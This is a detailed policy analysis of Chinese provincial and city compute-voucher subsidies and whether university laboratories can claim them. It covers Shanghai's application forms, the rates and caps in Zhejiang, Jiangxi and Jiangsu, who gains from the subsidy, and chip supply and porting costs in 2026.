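Press reports have confused both the rate and the budget. Tom's Hardware reported that Shanghai would cover up to 80 percent of AI rental fees. Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* repeated the figure and credited DigiTimes, a technology newspaper. The official measures contain no 80 percent rate. A laboratory that relied on these reports would expect to pay 200,000 yuan of a 1 million yuan bill, but at the city's rate it would pay at least 700,000 yuan.

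The 1 billion yuan budget figure comes from a Shanghai investment conference in March 2026. GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) reported it as yearly spending on compute vouchers. In the 2025 measures, 1 billion yuan is the combined total for compute, model and corpus vouchers. The measures do not describe any of these sums as yearly.

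*Shanghai to Offer USD1.4 Billion of AI Subsidies to Drive Adoption, Innovation* (Jin, 2025) makes a larger mistake. It reports 6 billion yuan for computing and 10 billion in total, both ten times too high. The Chinese text gives the compute budget as 6亿 yuan, which is 600 million. The city's own English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), gives the correct budget and the 30 percent rate but leaves out the possibility of 100 percent.

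In July 2026, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission also issued *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), a set of measures to bring AI into factories. Yicai Global (2026) reported that companies renting computing power to develop and deploy industrial models and agents could get up to 40 million yuan. Its report did not mention universities.

### Who may apply in Shanghai

The commission opened this year's applications with *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Any unit (单位) that lawfully operates in the city and can independently bear civil liability may apply, provided it has sound finances and a good credit record. The project must not have received other city funding. A university meets the liability requirement because it is a legal person.

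单位 is a general word for an organization, and the commission seems to have chosen it on purpose. When it wants only companies to apply, it uses the word for company (企业), as in a 2025 call for equipment-renewal subsidies. Its 2026 call for AI-for-science projects, which supports young scientists, uses nearly the same wording as the voucher call. Many young scientists work at universities, so the commission probably regards universities as organizations that can apply.

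The forms, however, seem to be written for companies. The sample audit report is addressed to a limited company and has blanks for its registered capital, three largest shareholders and business scope. According to the instructions, applicants need a business licence to get the required digital certificate. In a table of core research staff, they must state whether each person is a current employee and pays tax in Shanghai. Doctoral students, who run many of the experiments in university laboratories, are usually not employees.

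These forms are weaker evidence than the eligibility rule, because the commission appears to have reused old ones. The incubator's recommendation letter lists computing rental as "direction two" of the scheme, but in the 2026 call direction two is the model voucher. The sample usage record has dates from early 2025. Whoever prepared the forms may not have thought about universities.

There seems to be no public list of recipients, nor any report of a university receiving a Shanghai compute voucher. This is only weak evidence that none has, since universities have little reason to announce a discount on their computing bills. To be sure, a university can ask its district government, which checks each application before the commission sees it.

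A university can apply directly or let its computing provider apply through the city's computing platform. Applying through the provider may mean less paperwork for the university, although the commission published forms only for direct applications. A university that applies directly must put its electronic seal on every attachment, or the commission treats the application as not submitted.

Shanghai's voucher covers developing and applying large models and agents, which is broader than the training Shenzhen supports. A hospital research group that rents chips to run a finished model that helps doctors sort scans would have a reasonable case for claiming it. A study that only measures the model's mistakes is less certain to qualify, because the commission does not say whether testing counts as application.

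A university that missed the first round, in May 2026, can apply in a later one. The commission planned four rounds for the year and said it would hold the later ones in the first month of each quarter, which suggests July and October, with the fourth presumably in January 2027.

### The usage record

The commission wants to know how much of the rented computing an applicant used, and its call includes a sample record to show how to report this. The imaginary applicant in the sample rents 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days, which makes 11,520 card-days. It trains two models on them:

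| Task | Chips | Days | Card-days used |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, stage one | 72 | 50.88 | 3,663.00 |
| First model, stage two | 72 | 21.96 | 1,581.00 |
| Second model, stage one | 56 | 27.20 | 1,523.28 |
| Second model, stage two | 56 | 32.31 | 1,809.22 |
| First model, stage three | 128 | 12.61 | 1,613.55 |
| Total | | | 10,190.05 |

The applicant used 10,190.05 of its 11,520 card-days, or 88.46 percent. The other 1,330 went unused, mostly because the 56 chips assigned to the second model were idle before, between and after its two stages.

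The commission uses this record to check and calculate the subsidy, but it doesn't publish the formula. The subsidy might be based on all the computing the applicant rented or only on what the applicant used. At the illustrative price of 200 yuan per card-day, the sample rental costs about 2.3 million yuan. A 30 percent subsidy would be 691,200 yuan on the whole rental or about 611,400 yuan on the used part, so the applicant would receive roughly 80,000 yuan less if idle chips were excluded.

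That difference could matter more to a university than to a company, because academic experiments often have long pauses. The group in the earlier example needs ten five-day training runs on 64 chips. If it rents the chips for 60 days and spends the extra ten days studying its results, it uses 3,200 of 3,840 card-days, or 83 percent. If a surprising result makes it stop for a month and it keeps the chips for 90 days, its usage falls to 56 percent. The group could avoid this by renting the chips separately for each run, if a provider will agree to such short contracts.

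For every task, the applicant must report the chip model, the number of chips, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data, the start and end times to the second, and the name of the matching log file. It must also bring the logs to the review, with software to search them, so that reviewers can check any line.

Some laboratories already have most of this information. The log names in the sample come from Slurm, a free program that many universities use to share a cluster among researchers. Slurm can record each job's start time, end time and resource use. A laboratory that runs all its work through such a program could produce most of the record automatically if it keeps the logs and gives its jobs sensible names.

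Documenting compute use is harder for a laboratory that works less formally. A student may reserve eight chips for a week and try out ideas by hand, without ever starting a job that looks like a training run, and so might have little to show a reviewer even though the chips were useful. A group that trains 500 small networks to compare them might need 500 lines in the record. The form also uses tokens as the unit for training data, which suits text but not the hours of recorded movement that a robotics group might use.

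The applicant also has to describe what each model achieved. The commission's examples are improvements to products, such as drawing human hands more accurately or generating smoother camera movements in video. An academic group may have used its computing to find that a method doesn't work. The group could report that on the form, but the commission doesn't indicate how reviewers would treat it.

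The final requirement is an audit by an accounting firm, which lists the spending by provider and chip model and matches each payment to a contract, an accounting voucher, a bank receipt and the provider's statement. A university that combines several laboratories' rentals would have to collect these documents from every laboratory. The call sets no minimum bill, but an audit may not be worth the fee for a small one. On a 100,000 yuan rental, the city pays at most 30,000 yuan, and the auditor's fee would presumably come out of that.

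## What do Zhejiang and Guangdong offer, and how do the five places compare?

In 2024, Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, limited its own compute voucher to companies, so Zhejiang University could not claim it. A later draft would have let the university claim a national voucher through the city, covering up to 30 percent of the university's compute bill. In Guangdong outside Shenzhen, the terms for universities are much less clear.

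### Hangzhou's rules since 2024

Hangzhou's economy and informatization bureau runs the voucher under the city's 2024 measures. A company can get back up to 30 percent of its computing contract if it uses Chinese-made computing equipment, or if it builds services on a registered foundation model that handles several kinds of data. The limit is 20 percent for other computing.

A company can claim up to 8 million yuan a year, although the city may allow more for firms that develop such foundation models. A company renting Chinese-made chips reaches this cap with a contract of about 27 million yuan. The yearly total of 250 million yuan would cover 31 companies at the cap.

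It is unclear which rules apply in 2026. The 2024 measures were to run until the end of 2027, but the city's April 2025 draft plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）（征求意见稿）*, included a clause repealing them. The city released the final plan on 4 June 2025, according to *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025). If the final plan kept that clause, the 2024 measures lapsed more than a year ago.

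The budget seems unchanged. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) gives a total of 1 billion yuan over four years, or 250 million a year. It also mentions a combined subsidy of 60 percent for companies, whereas the highest combined rate for computing in the draft was 45 percent. The city may have decided to add its own 30 percent to a national 30 percent, but the report does not break the figure down.

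### Could Zhejiang University claim?

Zhejiang University could not claim the city voucher under the 2024 measures, and the April 2025 draft would not have changed that, because in both the city offers the voucher to "user companies" (用户企业).

The same paragraph of the draft also covers a national "smart voucher" (智能券), for which the city lists companies, universities and research institutions as eligible. A university would get back 30 percent of what it spends on Chinese-made computing and 10 percent of what it spends on other computing. It would also get 30 percent of its spending on model services and data, which is more than Shenzhen now offers a university for using other people's models.

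A company that meets the conditions for the city voucher could combine the two and get back 45 percent of the cost of Chinese-made computing, or 25 percent for other computing. A university doesn't meet those conditions, so it could not. If a laboratory at Zhejiang University and an eligible company in Hangzhou each rented Chinese-made chips for 1.2 million yuan, the university would get back 360,000 yuan and the company 540,000. For foreign chips at the same price, the university would get back 120,000 yuan and the company 300,000.

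Zhejiang University can probably get some support if the final plan kept the draft's wording and the national money is available. Before signing a contract, it would need to see the Chinese text of the final plan and a current application guide. The draft put the development and reform commission in charge of the whole policy, so that is the office to ask first.

The draft's wording could also matter in Shanghai, which recommends applicants for the national voucher. If universities in Hangzhou are eligible under the national rules, universities elsewhere presumably are too. A Shanghai university unsure about the city's own voucher could ask about both at the same time.

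### District money in Binjiang and Xihu

Binjiang, a high-tech district in southern Hangzhou, has subsidized computing since 2024 under *关于进一步推动集成电路和算力产业高质量发展的若干政策*, its policy for chips and computing. It pays up to half of a contract with one facility, the Hangzhou AI Computing Center, to a maximum of 1 million yuan a year. The stated aim is to help small and medium-sized companies.

The policy as a whole applies to companies and public institutions working on AI or chips inside the district. A research institute that a university set up there as a separate public institution could therefore arguably apply, but a laboratory on a campus in another district could not.

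In March 2026 Binjiang added a subsidy of 60 percent for "one-person companies", businesses in which a founder uses AI to do work that would once have needed staff. 孟, 肖 and 涂 (2026) report in *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* that the district and Alibaba Cloud connected their systems, so companies on the district's list receive the subsidy as credit in their cloud accounts without filling in a form. One recipient has a core team of eight, so eligibility evidently isn't limited to founders working alone.

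Another recipient, founded by a Zhejiang University graduate, sells software that drafts bids for contracts. It spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing and received its first credit, a little over 20,000 yuan, in October. A university laboratory doing similar work would not have been eligible for this subsidy.

Xihu, the district where Zhejiang University has its main campus, has paid 16.6 million yuan in district compute subsidies since 2024, in 75 awards to small and medium-sized companies, according to 项, 胡 and 郑 (2026), in *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌*. The average award was about 221,000 yuan. A company that makes an AI weather model received 1.47 million yuan in 2025, almost 9 percent of the total.

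Xihu recently paid out a larger sum, 26.85 million yuan, in vouchers for open-source AI communities. The district hosts ModelScope, which also takes part in Beijing's open-source track. The money is meant to cut costs for small teams and individual developers. 项 and colleagues don't describe how a developer gets a share, but a doctoral student might qualify as an individual even where the university could not qualify.

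### The province and its other cities

Zhejiang has no single voucher fund that universities can apply to. The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) encourages local governments that can afford vouchers to issue them. It suggests rates of up to 30 percent for Chinese-controlled computing and up to 10 percent for other computing, with a cap of 8 million yuan. The measures run from 31 May 2025 to the end of 2027 (GMT8 Press, 2025).

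The province does not specify who may claim vouchers. A draft of its general economic policy for 2025, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）（征求意见稿）*, describes them as a way to cut companies' computing costs and offers some provincial money toward them. But the province's AI measures encourage universities and hospitals to use AI through cloud services, so a city that lets universities claim vouchers would be acting in line with provincial policy.

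Wenzhou, a port city in the south of the province, did so. Its rules, *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）*, took effect in October 2025 and name companies, universities and research institutions. Wenzhou uses the province's rates of 30 and 10 percent, but its cap is only 500,000 yuan a year for each organization. The city's districts pay the money and write their own application guides.

Wenzhou also opens its model voucher to universities, again at up to 30 percent and 500,000 yuan a year. The voucher covers API fees and the cost of running someone else's model privately. The work must apply models in a particular field, so a laboratory adapting a model to read medical records has a clear case. As in Shanghai, it is unclear whether a laboratory that only tests a model for errors would qualify.

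Jiaxing, between Hangzhou and Shanghai, offers companies up to 2 million yuan a year for AI computing and supercomputing under 嘉兴市人民政府办公室's *嘉兴市支持人工智能OPC创新发展的若干措施（试行）* (2026). The measures are meant for one-person companies and offer universities no compute subsidy.

Hangzhou and Ningbo are the two centres of Zhejiang's AI plans, and the provincial measures allow Ningbo to issue vouchers. The terms of any Ningbo scheme, including whether universities can claim, still need to be checked.

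### Guangdong outside Shenzhen's scheme

Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong, drafted its voucher to reduce companies' costs, which suggests that universities were not the main target, though they may still be eligible. A university in Guangzhou would need the final text and an application guide to know whether it can claim. The terms of any voucher from the province itself, or from the data-centre cluster at Shaoguan in the north, also still need to be checked.

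The Qianhai cooperation zone, inside Shenzhen, has its own incentives, some of them unrelated to computing. The first listed in CSET's translation of the zone's AI measures is an office rent subsidy. It is open to AI companies that started operating in the zone after 1 January 2023 and have more than 20 million yuan of paid-in capital. They can get 60 yuan per square metre per month for three years, up to 3 million yuan a year, which is enough for about 4,200 square metres. A university laboratory would not qualify, because it is not a company with paid-in capital.

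### Paying builders and paying users

Local governments also subsidize the construction of data centres, so headlines about "computing subsidies" can refer to either kind of support. Hangzhou's 2024 measures include both. For a new computing facility that costs at least 50 million yuan and fits the government's plans, the city pays part of the interest on the builder's loan. The subsidy is capped at 1.5 percentage points, half the interest paid, or 10 million yuan a year, whichever is lowest.

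For example, a builder that borrows 100 million yuan at 3 percent pays 3 million a year in interest, and the city can cover 1.5 million of it. The builder keeps this money even if no university rents its chips. University users benefit only if the builder passes on some of the saving through lower prices, which the city doesn't require.

Shanghai makes the same division. Besides the voucher, its 2025 measures offer up to 10 percent of the cost of installing Chinese-controlled facilities. Zhejiang's provincial measures also encourage loan subsidies for builders but bar them for projects outside national and provincial plans. The province also tells local governments and state-owned firms that they should generally not invest in small computing facilities.

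Universities can also supply computing. Beijing's compute innovation voucher covers up to 25 percent of a small firm's computing bill, according to 北京青年报. To be a supplier, a university needs at least 300 petaflops of AI capacity, so a typical laboratory cluster would be far too small.

### The schemes side by side

The table compares the main voucher in each place. Zhejiang has two rows because its cities differ, and Jiangxi and Jiangsu are included for contrast. "Unknown" marks a term not yet checked against an official text, so the place may still have a rule on it.

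| Place | Department in charge | Universities named? | Highest rate | Yearly cap per claimant | Minimum spend | Yearly budget | Year of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | economy and informatization | no, but new-type R&D institutions are | 10–50%, by track | 300,000 to 30 million yuan, by track | 20 million yuan on one track | unknown | 2026 |
| Shanghai | economy and informatization | no, but any "unit" may apply | 30% from the city | none stated | none stated | 600 million yuan in total, not stated as yearly | 2025, with a 2026 call |
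| Shenzhen | science and technology | yes | 50% | 10 million yuan | 500,000 yuan in 2025; unclear for 2026 | part of up to 500 million yuan | 2025 and 2026 |
| Zhejiang: Hangzhou | economy and informatization | no | 30%, or 20% for other computing | 8 million yuan | none stated | 250 million yuan | 2024; may have lapsed |
| Zhejiang: Wenzhou | data bureau and districts | yes | 30%, or 10% for other computing | 500,000 yuan | none stated | unknown | 2025 |
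| Guangdong: Guangzhou | three departments jointly | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | draft only |
| Jiangxi | development and reform | yes | 20% | 1 million yuan | about 50,000 yuan | 30 million yuan in the first round | 2026 |
| Jiangsu | development and reform | yes | 50%, province and city together | 5 million yuan | unknown | unknown | 2026 |

The department in charge is a fairly good predictor of whether universities can claim. Beijing and Hangzhou put industrial departments in charge of their vouchers and left universities out, while other departments run all four schemes in the table that name universities. The sample is small, and Beijing's compute innovation voucher is a counterexample. The science and technology commission runs it, but only small firms and start-up teams can claim.

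The ten training runs described earlier, which cost 640,000 yuan at 200 yuan per card-day, show what the differences are worth to one laboratory:

- In Shenzhen, the city would cover up to 320,000 yuan, and Jiangsu's limit is the same.
- In Wenzhou, the university could get 192,000 yuan if it used Chinese-made chips and 64,000 if it didn't. Hangzhou's draft terms for the national voucher give the same amounts.
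- In Shanghai, the city would pay up to 192,000 yuan if it accepts the university's application.
- In Jiangxi, the refund would be at most 128,000 yuan.
- Beijing's main voucher and Hangzhou's own would pay the university nothing.

For a whole university, the cap matters more than the rate. If one spent 30 million yuan on renting compute, Shenzhen would pay up to 10 million, Jiangsu 5 million, Jiangxi 1 million and Wenzhou 500,000. Wenzhou's rate is 30 percent, but its payment would cover less than 2 percent of the bill.

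### Jiangxi and Jiangsu admit universities by name

Under Jiangxi's 2026 rules, a university can claim for supercomputing as well as AI computing, which would include, say, a climate simulation.

The 20 percent rate is not guaranteed, because the province can lower it if approved claims exceed the year's budget. If claims at the full rate came to 60 million yuan and the budget was 30 million, an equal cut would leave every claimant with 10 percent. The laboratory in the example would then get 64,000 yuan instead of 128,000, and would learn this only after paying for the computing.

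Jiangsu, a richer coastal province north of Zhejiang, announced its vouchers in October 2026. *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”* (许, 2026), a report from the newspaper 新华日报 (Xinhua Daily), lists companies, universities, research institutions and one-person companies as eligible for the "token voucher" (词元券). This voucher pays for AI computing, including chip rental, so it is a compute voucher despite its name. Shanghai's token voucher, by contrast, pays for access to models.

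Jiangsu's voucher covers training, inference and the use of AI agents. A group that rents chips to measure how often a finished model makes mistakes is therefore more likely to qualify there than in Shenzhen, which pays for inference only when it is used to check the results of training. Each city in Jiangsu sets its own rate below the 50 percent limit, so a university in Nanjing or Suzhou can't work out what it will save until its city publishes a rate.

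These two provinces include universities in their compute vouchers using the same basic method as the company schemes, so a government does not need to design a different kind of subsidy for them. The source of the money also does not seem to determine whether universities are eligible. Jiangxi pays for its voucher from funds for the digital economy and industrial development, and universities can still claim it.

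Hangzhou's draft is even better evidence that leaving universities out is a choice. Officials named universities as eligible for the national voucher but left them out of the city's own voucher in the same paragraph, so they can hardly have forgotten them. They did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the city and its districts share the cost of the city voucher, and helping a university pay for computing does not bring them the taxes and jobs that local companies provide.

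A scheme open to universities can still favour companies in how it calculates the award. Yuzhong district in Chongqing, for example, offers universities up to 1 million yuan for using approved public computing platforms, but it bases the amount partly on the applicant's revenue, investment and contribution to employment. A university laboratory with no sales could apply, but it would probably score poorly even if its experiment was good.

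## Do vouchers make computing cheaper for researchers, and on which chips?

Vouchers cut a university's bill most when providers have idle chips, and least when many buyers compete for a fixed supply. China has had both conditions at once, with some local data centres struggling to find customers while the best Nvidia chips remain hard to get. Which condition a laboratory faces depends largely on the chips it needs.

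### Idle data centres

The more hopeful account is that local governments built too many data centres and use vouchers to fill them, so researchers pay less. Tom's Hardware gave a version of this and said some data centres run at only 20 to 30 percent load, but it named no source for the figure.

The 20 to 30 percent utilisation figure seems to come from a July 2025 Reuters report, which Malay Mail (2025) carried. It is an informal estimate by four unnamed people, made after a three-year building boom. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* later applied the same range to some centres in western China and compared it with a policy goal of more than 60 percent. Neither article defines utilisation.

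A centre's utilisation rate depends heavily on how it is defined. The centre might count the share of its chips that customers have rented, or the share of rented time in which the chips are running jobs. Engineers also compare the calculations a training job performs with the chips' theoretical maximum. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2025) describes 40 to 50 percent as a good result on that last measure, so a centre with every chip rented and busy could still report 45 percent. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives a figure under 5 percent, but that is for ordinary processors in privately held servers, not AI chips.

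The academy found that load varies widely between centres, and that those led by local governments or state-owned firms have the most room to improve. A centre in Ningbo reports usage above 80 percent since it opened in January 2023. A county-level centre in Lichuan, Hubei, passed 80 percent within three months of launching its main AI models. The academy presents both as success stories, so they are probably not typical, but they show that the figure of 20 to 30 percent does not apply to every centre.

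Spending and cancellations are better evidence of overbuilding. Using procurement documents, Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in 2024, ten times the 2023 figure. It also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The state planning agency responded by banning local governments from taking part in small computing projects.

A laboratory cannot always use idle chips in another province. A centre in Xinjiang could train a model for a group in Shenzhen, since training does not need instant responses, but Shenzhen's voucher can be spent only with providers the city has approved. Many centres also mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, which makes it hard to combine them into one service. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that it could take one or two decades before computing jobs move freely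 between providers, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

### Scarce chips

In 2024, Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told the Financial Times that vouchers help with cost but "will not help with the scarcity of the resources", according to Tom's Hardware's *China provides computing vouchers for AI startups to train large language models*. A chip distributor cited by Silicon UK also said that supply of Huawei's Ascend 910B was very tight.

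A year later Chai told Reuters that building data centres in remote western provinces made no economic sense. The two remarks are compatible, because a country can have too many data centres in the wrong places, with chips few people want, and still be short of the chips most developers prefer.

Chai's objection still applied in 2026. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because the company could not buy enough chips. It spent 31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 40 percent of the 2025 total, so supply had presumably eased. Even so, 汤道生 (Tang Daosheng), who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in an interview with 杨 (2026), *算力网系统远比想象复杂*, that computing was still in short supply. Demand was also growing, with China's daily use of AI models rising from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data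 Administration figures cited by 中国信息通信研究院.

Capacity grew quickly too. The academy put national AI computing at 788 exaflops in June 2025, and the National Data Administration put it at 1,882 exaflops in March 2026. The two bodies may count differently, so the true growth could be less than the implied 2.4-fold rise. Deng (2026) reports in *China, long seen as the world's factory* that Beijing alone had 82 exaflops by July 2026 and planned to pass 130 by the end of the year.

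Most university work does not need the scarcest equipment. The academy estimates that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, but that a centre of around 100 petaflops can train or fine-tune models of up to roughly ten billion parameters. The ten training runs in the earlier example used 64 chips at a time. If those were Nvidia A100s, they would supply about 20 petaflops, well within the capacity of a small local centre. For researchers doing work on this scale, the 2024 objection applies only if their code needs Nvidia chips.

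### Who gains from the subsidy

Economists work out who gains from a subsidy by comparing how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which providers increase the computing they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change the amount they rent. It is negative, because buyers rent less as the price rises, so the formula uses its absolute value:

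buyer's share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

The formula follows from the extra computing buyers rent having to equal the extra computing providers supply. Suppose the subsidy is *s* yuan per card-day and the buyer's price falls by *b*, so the provider receives *s − b* more than before. Setting the two increases equal gives |demand elasticity| × *b* = supply elasticity × (*s − b*), and solving for *b*/*s* gives the buyer's share.

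Suppose a card-day costs 200 yuan and the government pays 20 yuan of it for every buyer in the market. Providers can offer much more computing for a small rise in price when chips are idle, but very little more when chips are scarce. No published study seems to have measured these elasticities for Chinese AI computing, so the values below are only illustrations.

| | Idle chips | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
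| Supply elasticity | 4 | 0.25 |
| Demand elasticity | −1 | −1 |
| Buyer's share of the subsidy | 80% | 20% |
| Buyer's price after the subsidy | 184 yuan | 196 yuan |
| Provider's income per card-day | 204 yuan | 216 yuan |
| Increase in computing rented | 8% | 2% |
| Saving on 3,200 card-days | 51,200 yuan | 12,800 yuan |

In both cases, the government spends 64,000 yuan on the laboratory's 3,200 card-days. When chips are scarce, 51,200 yuan of that goes to the provider through a higher price.

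The formula is exact only for small subsidies. If every buyer received a 50 percent voucher and the elasticities stayed constant, buyers would pay about 43 percent less than before when chips are idle. When chips are scarce, they would pay only 13 percent less, because the provider's price would rise by about 74 percent.

In practice, vouchers reach only some buyers, so a university with a voucher should keep most of the discount if it pays the same price as everyone else. The largest announced budgets, in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Wuhan and Beijing's development zone, total 1.55 billion yuan. 中国信息通信研究院 puts sales of AI cloud services to businesses at 80 billion yuan in 2025. Vouchers therefore amount to about 2 percent of that market, and probably less, since Shanghai's budget may cover more than one year. A subsidy of that size can hardly move the national price.

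A provider might still charge voucher holders more. In Shenzhen the provider files the claim, so it knows who has a voucher and could raise its quote to a university that expects the city to pay half. If it raised the price from 200 to 240 yuan, the university and the city would each pay 120 yuan instead of 100. Competition limits this, because Shenzhen does not cap the number of providers it approves. Beijing's economy and informatization bureau also requires the contract price to match the general market. A university can protect itself by getting a quote before it mentions the voucher.

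When chips are scarce, vouchers also affect who gets them. A Shenzhen laboratory with a voucher can outbid a Beijing laboratory without one, even if the total supply does not change. Chai's objection is therefore right about the country as a whole but too strong for a single laboratory that can find a supplier.

### What the records show about take-up

There seem to be no published figures for any of the five places on how many compute vouchers go unused, how much of the budget remains unspent, or how often a granted voucher is paid out. Xihu district's 75 awards show that some companies get paid, but not how many applied.

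Audits have so far revealed little about vouchers. The city auditor's report on Shenzhen's 2025 spending, 深圳市审计局's *深圳市2025年度本级预算执行和其他财政收支审计工作报告* (2026), does not mention training vouchers. It describes problems in other programmes, including car-replacement subsidies that took up to 166 working days to pay. The omission could mean that the auditors found no problems with the vouchers or that they did not examine them.

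There is no known published case of fraud in a compute voucher scheme, though the departments clearly consider it a risk. Beijing's applicants promise to return the full subsidy within six months if the bureau finds a breach and demands repayment. Shanghai's applicants sign a similar pledge.

Shanghai does publish individual payments for an older scheme, the innovation voucher, which helps small companies buy research services. The science and technology commission's list for one batch in 2025, *上海市2025年第三批科技创新券（仪器类）兑付清单*, gives the company, service provider and amount for each payment. The first nine payments are for 300,000 yuan each. Universities provided three of the nine services, so they benefited by selling research rather than buying it. One of them, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, developed a plasma disinfection device with a biotechnology firm. A similar list for compute vouchers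 would show whether any university has received one.

Researchers have tested innovation vouchers more rigorously in Europe. In 2004 the Dutch government held a lottery among about 1,000 small and medium-sized firms for 100 vouchers, each worth up to €7,500 of research from a public institute. Because the winners were chosen at random, researchers could use the losers to estimate what the winners would have done without a voucher. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) found that of every ten vouchers, eight paid for projects that would not otherwise have happened, one paid for a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused.

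A British trial in the Manchester area tested longer-term effects by giving 150 small firms, also chosen by lottery, £4,000 each toward work with a creative business. The firms were more innovative and had higher sales growth after six months, but Bakhshi and colleagues (2015) could no longer detect a significant difference after a year.

The Dutch result probably overstates the effect of compute vouchers. The Dutch voucher could cover a whole project and introduced firms to research institutes they had never worked with. A university laboratory that rents chips already knows it needs them, and in Shenzhen it has to sign the contract before it applies. It would probably have done some of that computing anyway, in which case the voucher saves the university money without producing much extra research. The effect should be larger for laboratories that could not otherwise afford an experiment.

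Neither trial provides much evidence about prices. There were few Dutch vouchers, and a research institute can usually take on another small project, unlike a data centre with no free chips.

### Which chips qualify

Beijing has the clearest exclusion. Its 2026 rules bar support for computing equipment that national authorities have explicitly called a security risk or advised against using. The bureau does not name any chips, so an institute that rents Nvidia chips has to check what the authorities have announced about that model. It also risks losing the subsidy if they issue a warning after it signs the contract but before it files the claim, because the bureau does not say which date counts.

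The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization appears more relaxed. Its sample audit report lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 beside Huawei's Ascend 910B, and its sample usage record lists the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. Exporters need a US licence to send the A100 or H100 to China. The commission may have listed these chips only as examples, and a particular rental may not qualify. But it probably would not have put Nvidia chips on an official form if all of them were ineligible.

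In Zhejiang, the voucher rate depends on the chip. At Wenzhou's rates, a university pays 70 percent of the bill for Chinese-made computing and 90 percent for the rest, so Chinese chips are cheaper for it unless the job's bill before the voucher is more than about 29 percent higher on them (0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29). If that bill is the same on both, the university saves a fifth of it by using Chinese chips and can put the money toward adapting its code.

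Binjiang's subsidy pays only for computing at the Hangzhou AI Computing Center, which runs entirely on Chinese hardware and software, so companies and institutes can't spend it on foreign chips. The central government also favours Chinese chips. Since November 2025, data centres that use them have been eligible for electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent, according to The Strategist. The subsidies partly offset the cost of the extra power these less advanced chips need, and providers could pass some of the saving on to users.

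### Moving research code to Chinese chips

Most AI research code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's Ascend chips use different software, so a laboratory that switches to them may have to replace parts of its code, check that the results still match, and make the new version fast enough to be affordable. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) says the cost of rewriting and adapting code for another maker's chips is often huge, even for companies.

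Guangdong Telecom's engineers tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model for a large Ascend system, using a testing platform developed by China Telecom's research institute. They changed how the model divides work between chips and how the chips exchange data. The academy reported that each chip's output rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3, depending on the task. A laboratory without such help would have to pay for the slower version. If a job takes 1,000 card-days after tuning, it would take 2,500 to 4,300 without it. At 200 yuan per card-day, the untuned job would cost 500,000 to 860,000 yuan instead of 200,000. Even with a voucher for half the cost, the laboratory would pay more than the full price of the tuned job.

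This case is extreme for a university because the model is enormous and the engineers were running it rather than training it. A group that fine-tunes a popular small model may find that the data centre has already adapted it. The Nanjing computing centre, whose users include universities, has adapted more than 150 widely used models to its systems. A power company working with the equipment maker ZTE adapted more than 140 models to Chinese chips and matched Nvidia's accuracy when running them.

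Switching chips is harder for laboratories that write their own low-level code. A group that has built a new way for a model to process long texts cannot rely on someone else having adapted it, and a student may have to spend weeks converting it before the research can start. No university laboratory appears to have published a full account of the time and money such a switch took. A short trial on a few chips would let a group estimate both before it signs a contract. Jiangxi's voucher also covers technical help with adapting work to the chips.

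### Chip supply in late 2026

Chinese companies supplied more than 820,000 of the 2.7 million AI chips sold in China in 2024, or about 30 percent, up from 15 percent the year before. Quality remained the bigger problem. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that practitioners at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the international leaders. The most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on newer Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

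Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips and was due in the fourth quarter of 2026. Triolo expects the first systems to go to Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecoms operators, state-owned firms and laboratories that need all-Chinese equipment. A university would most likely rent access from one of those clouds, and a voucher could help pay for it if the cloud is an approved provider. Graylin and colleagues also expected more Chinese-made clusters of other kinds by the end of the year, which should ease the shortage for work that can run on them.

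The US tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in the same quarter. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule closes off a way for Chinese developers to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a Business Times report of November 2026.

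The rule's focus on companies suggests that universities are not its main target, but it may still cover a university that rents chips abroad, depending on how it defines customers. A foreign data centre might also refuse all Chinese customers to avoid applying for a licence. Some Chinese universities already face separate US restrictions because they are on the Entity List, a register of organizations to which US exports require a licence.

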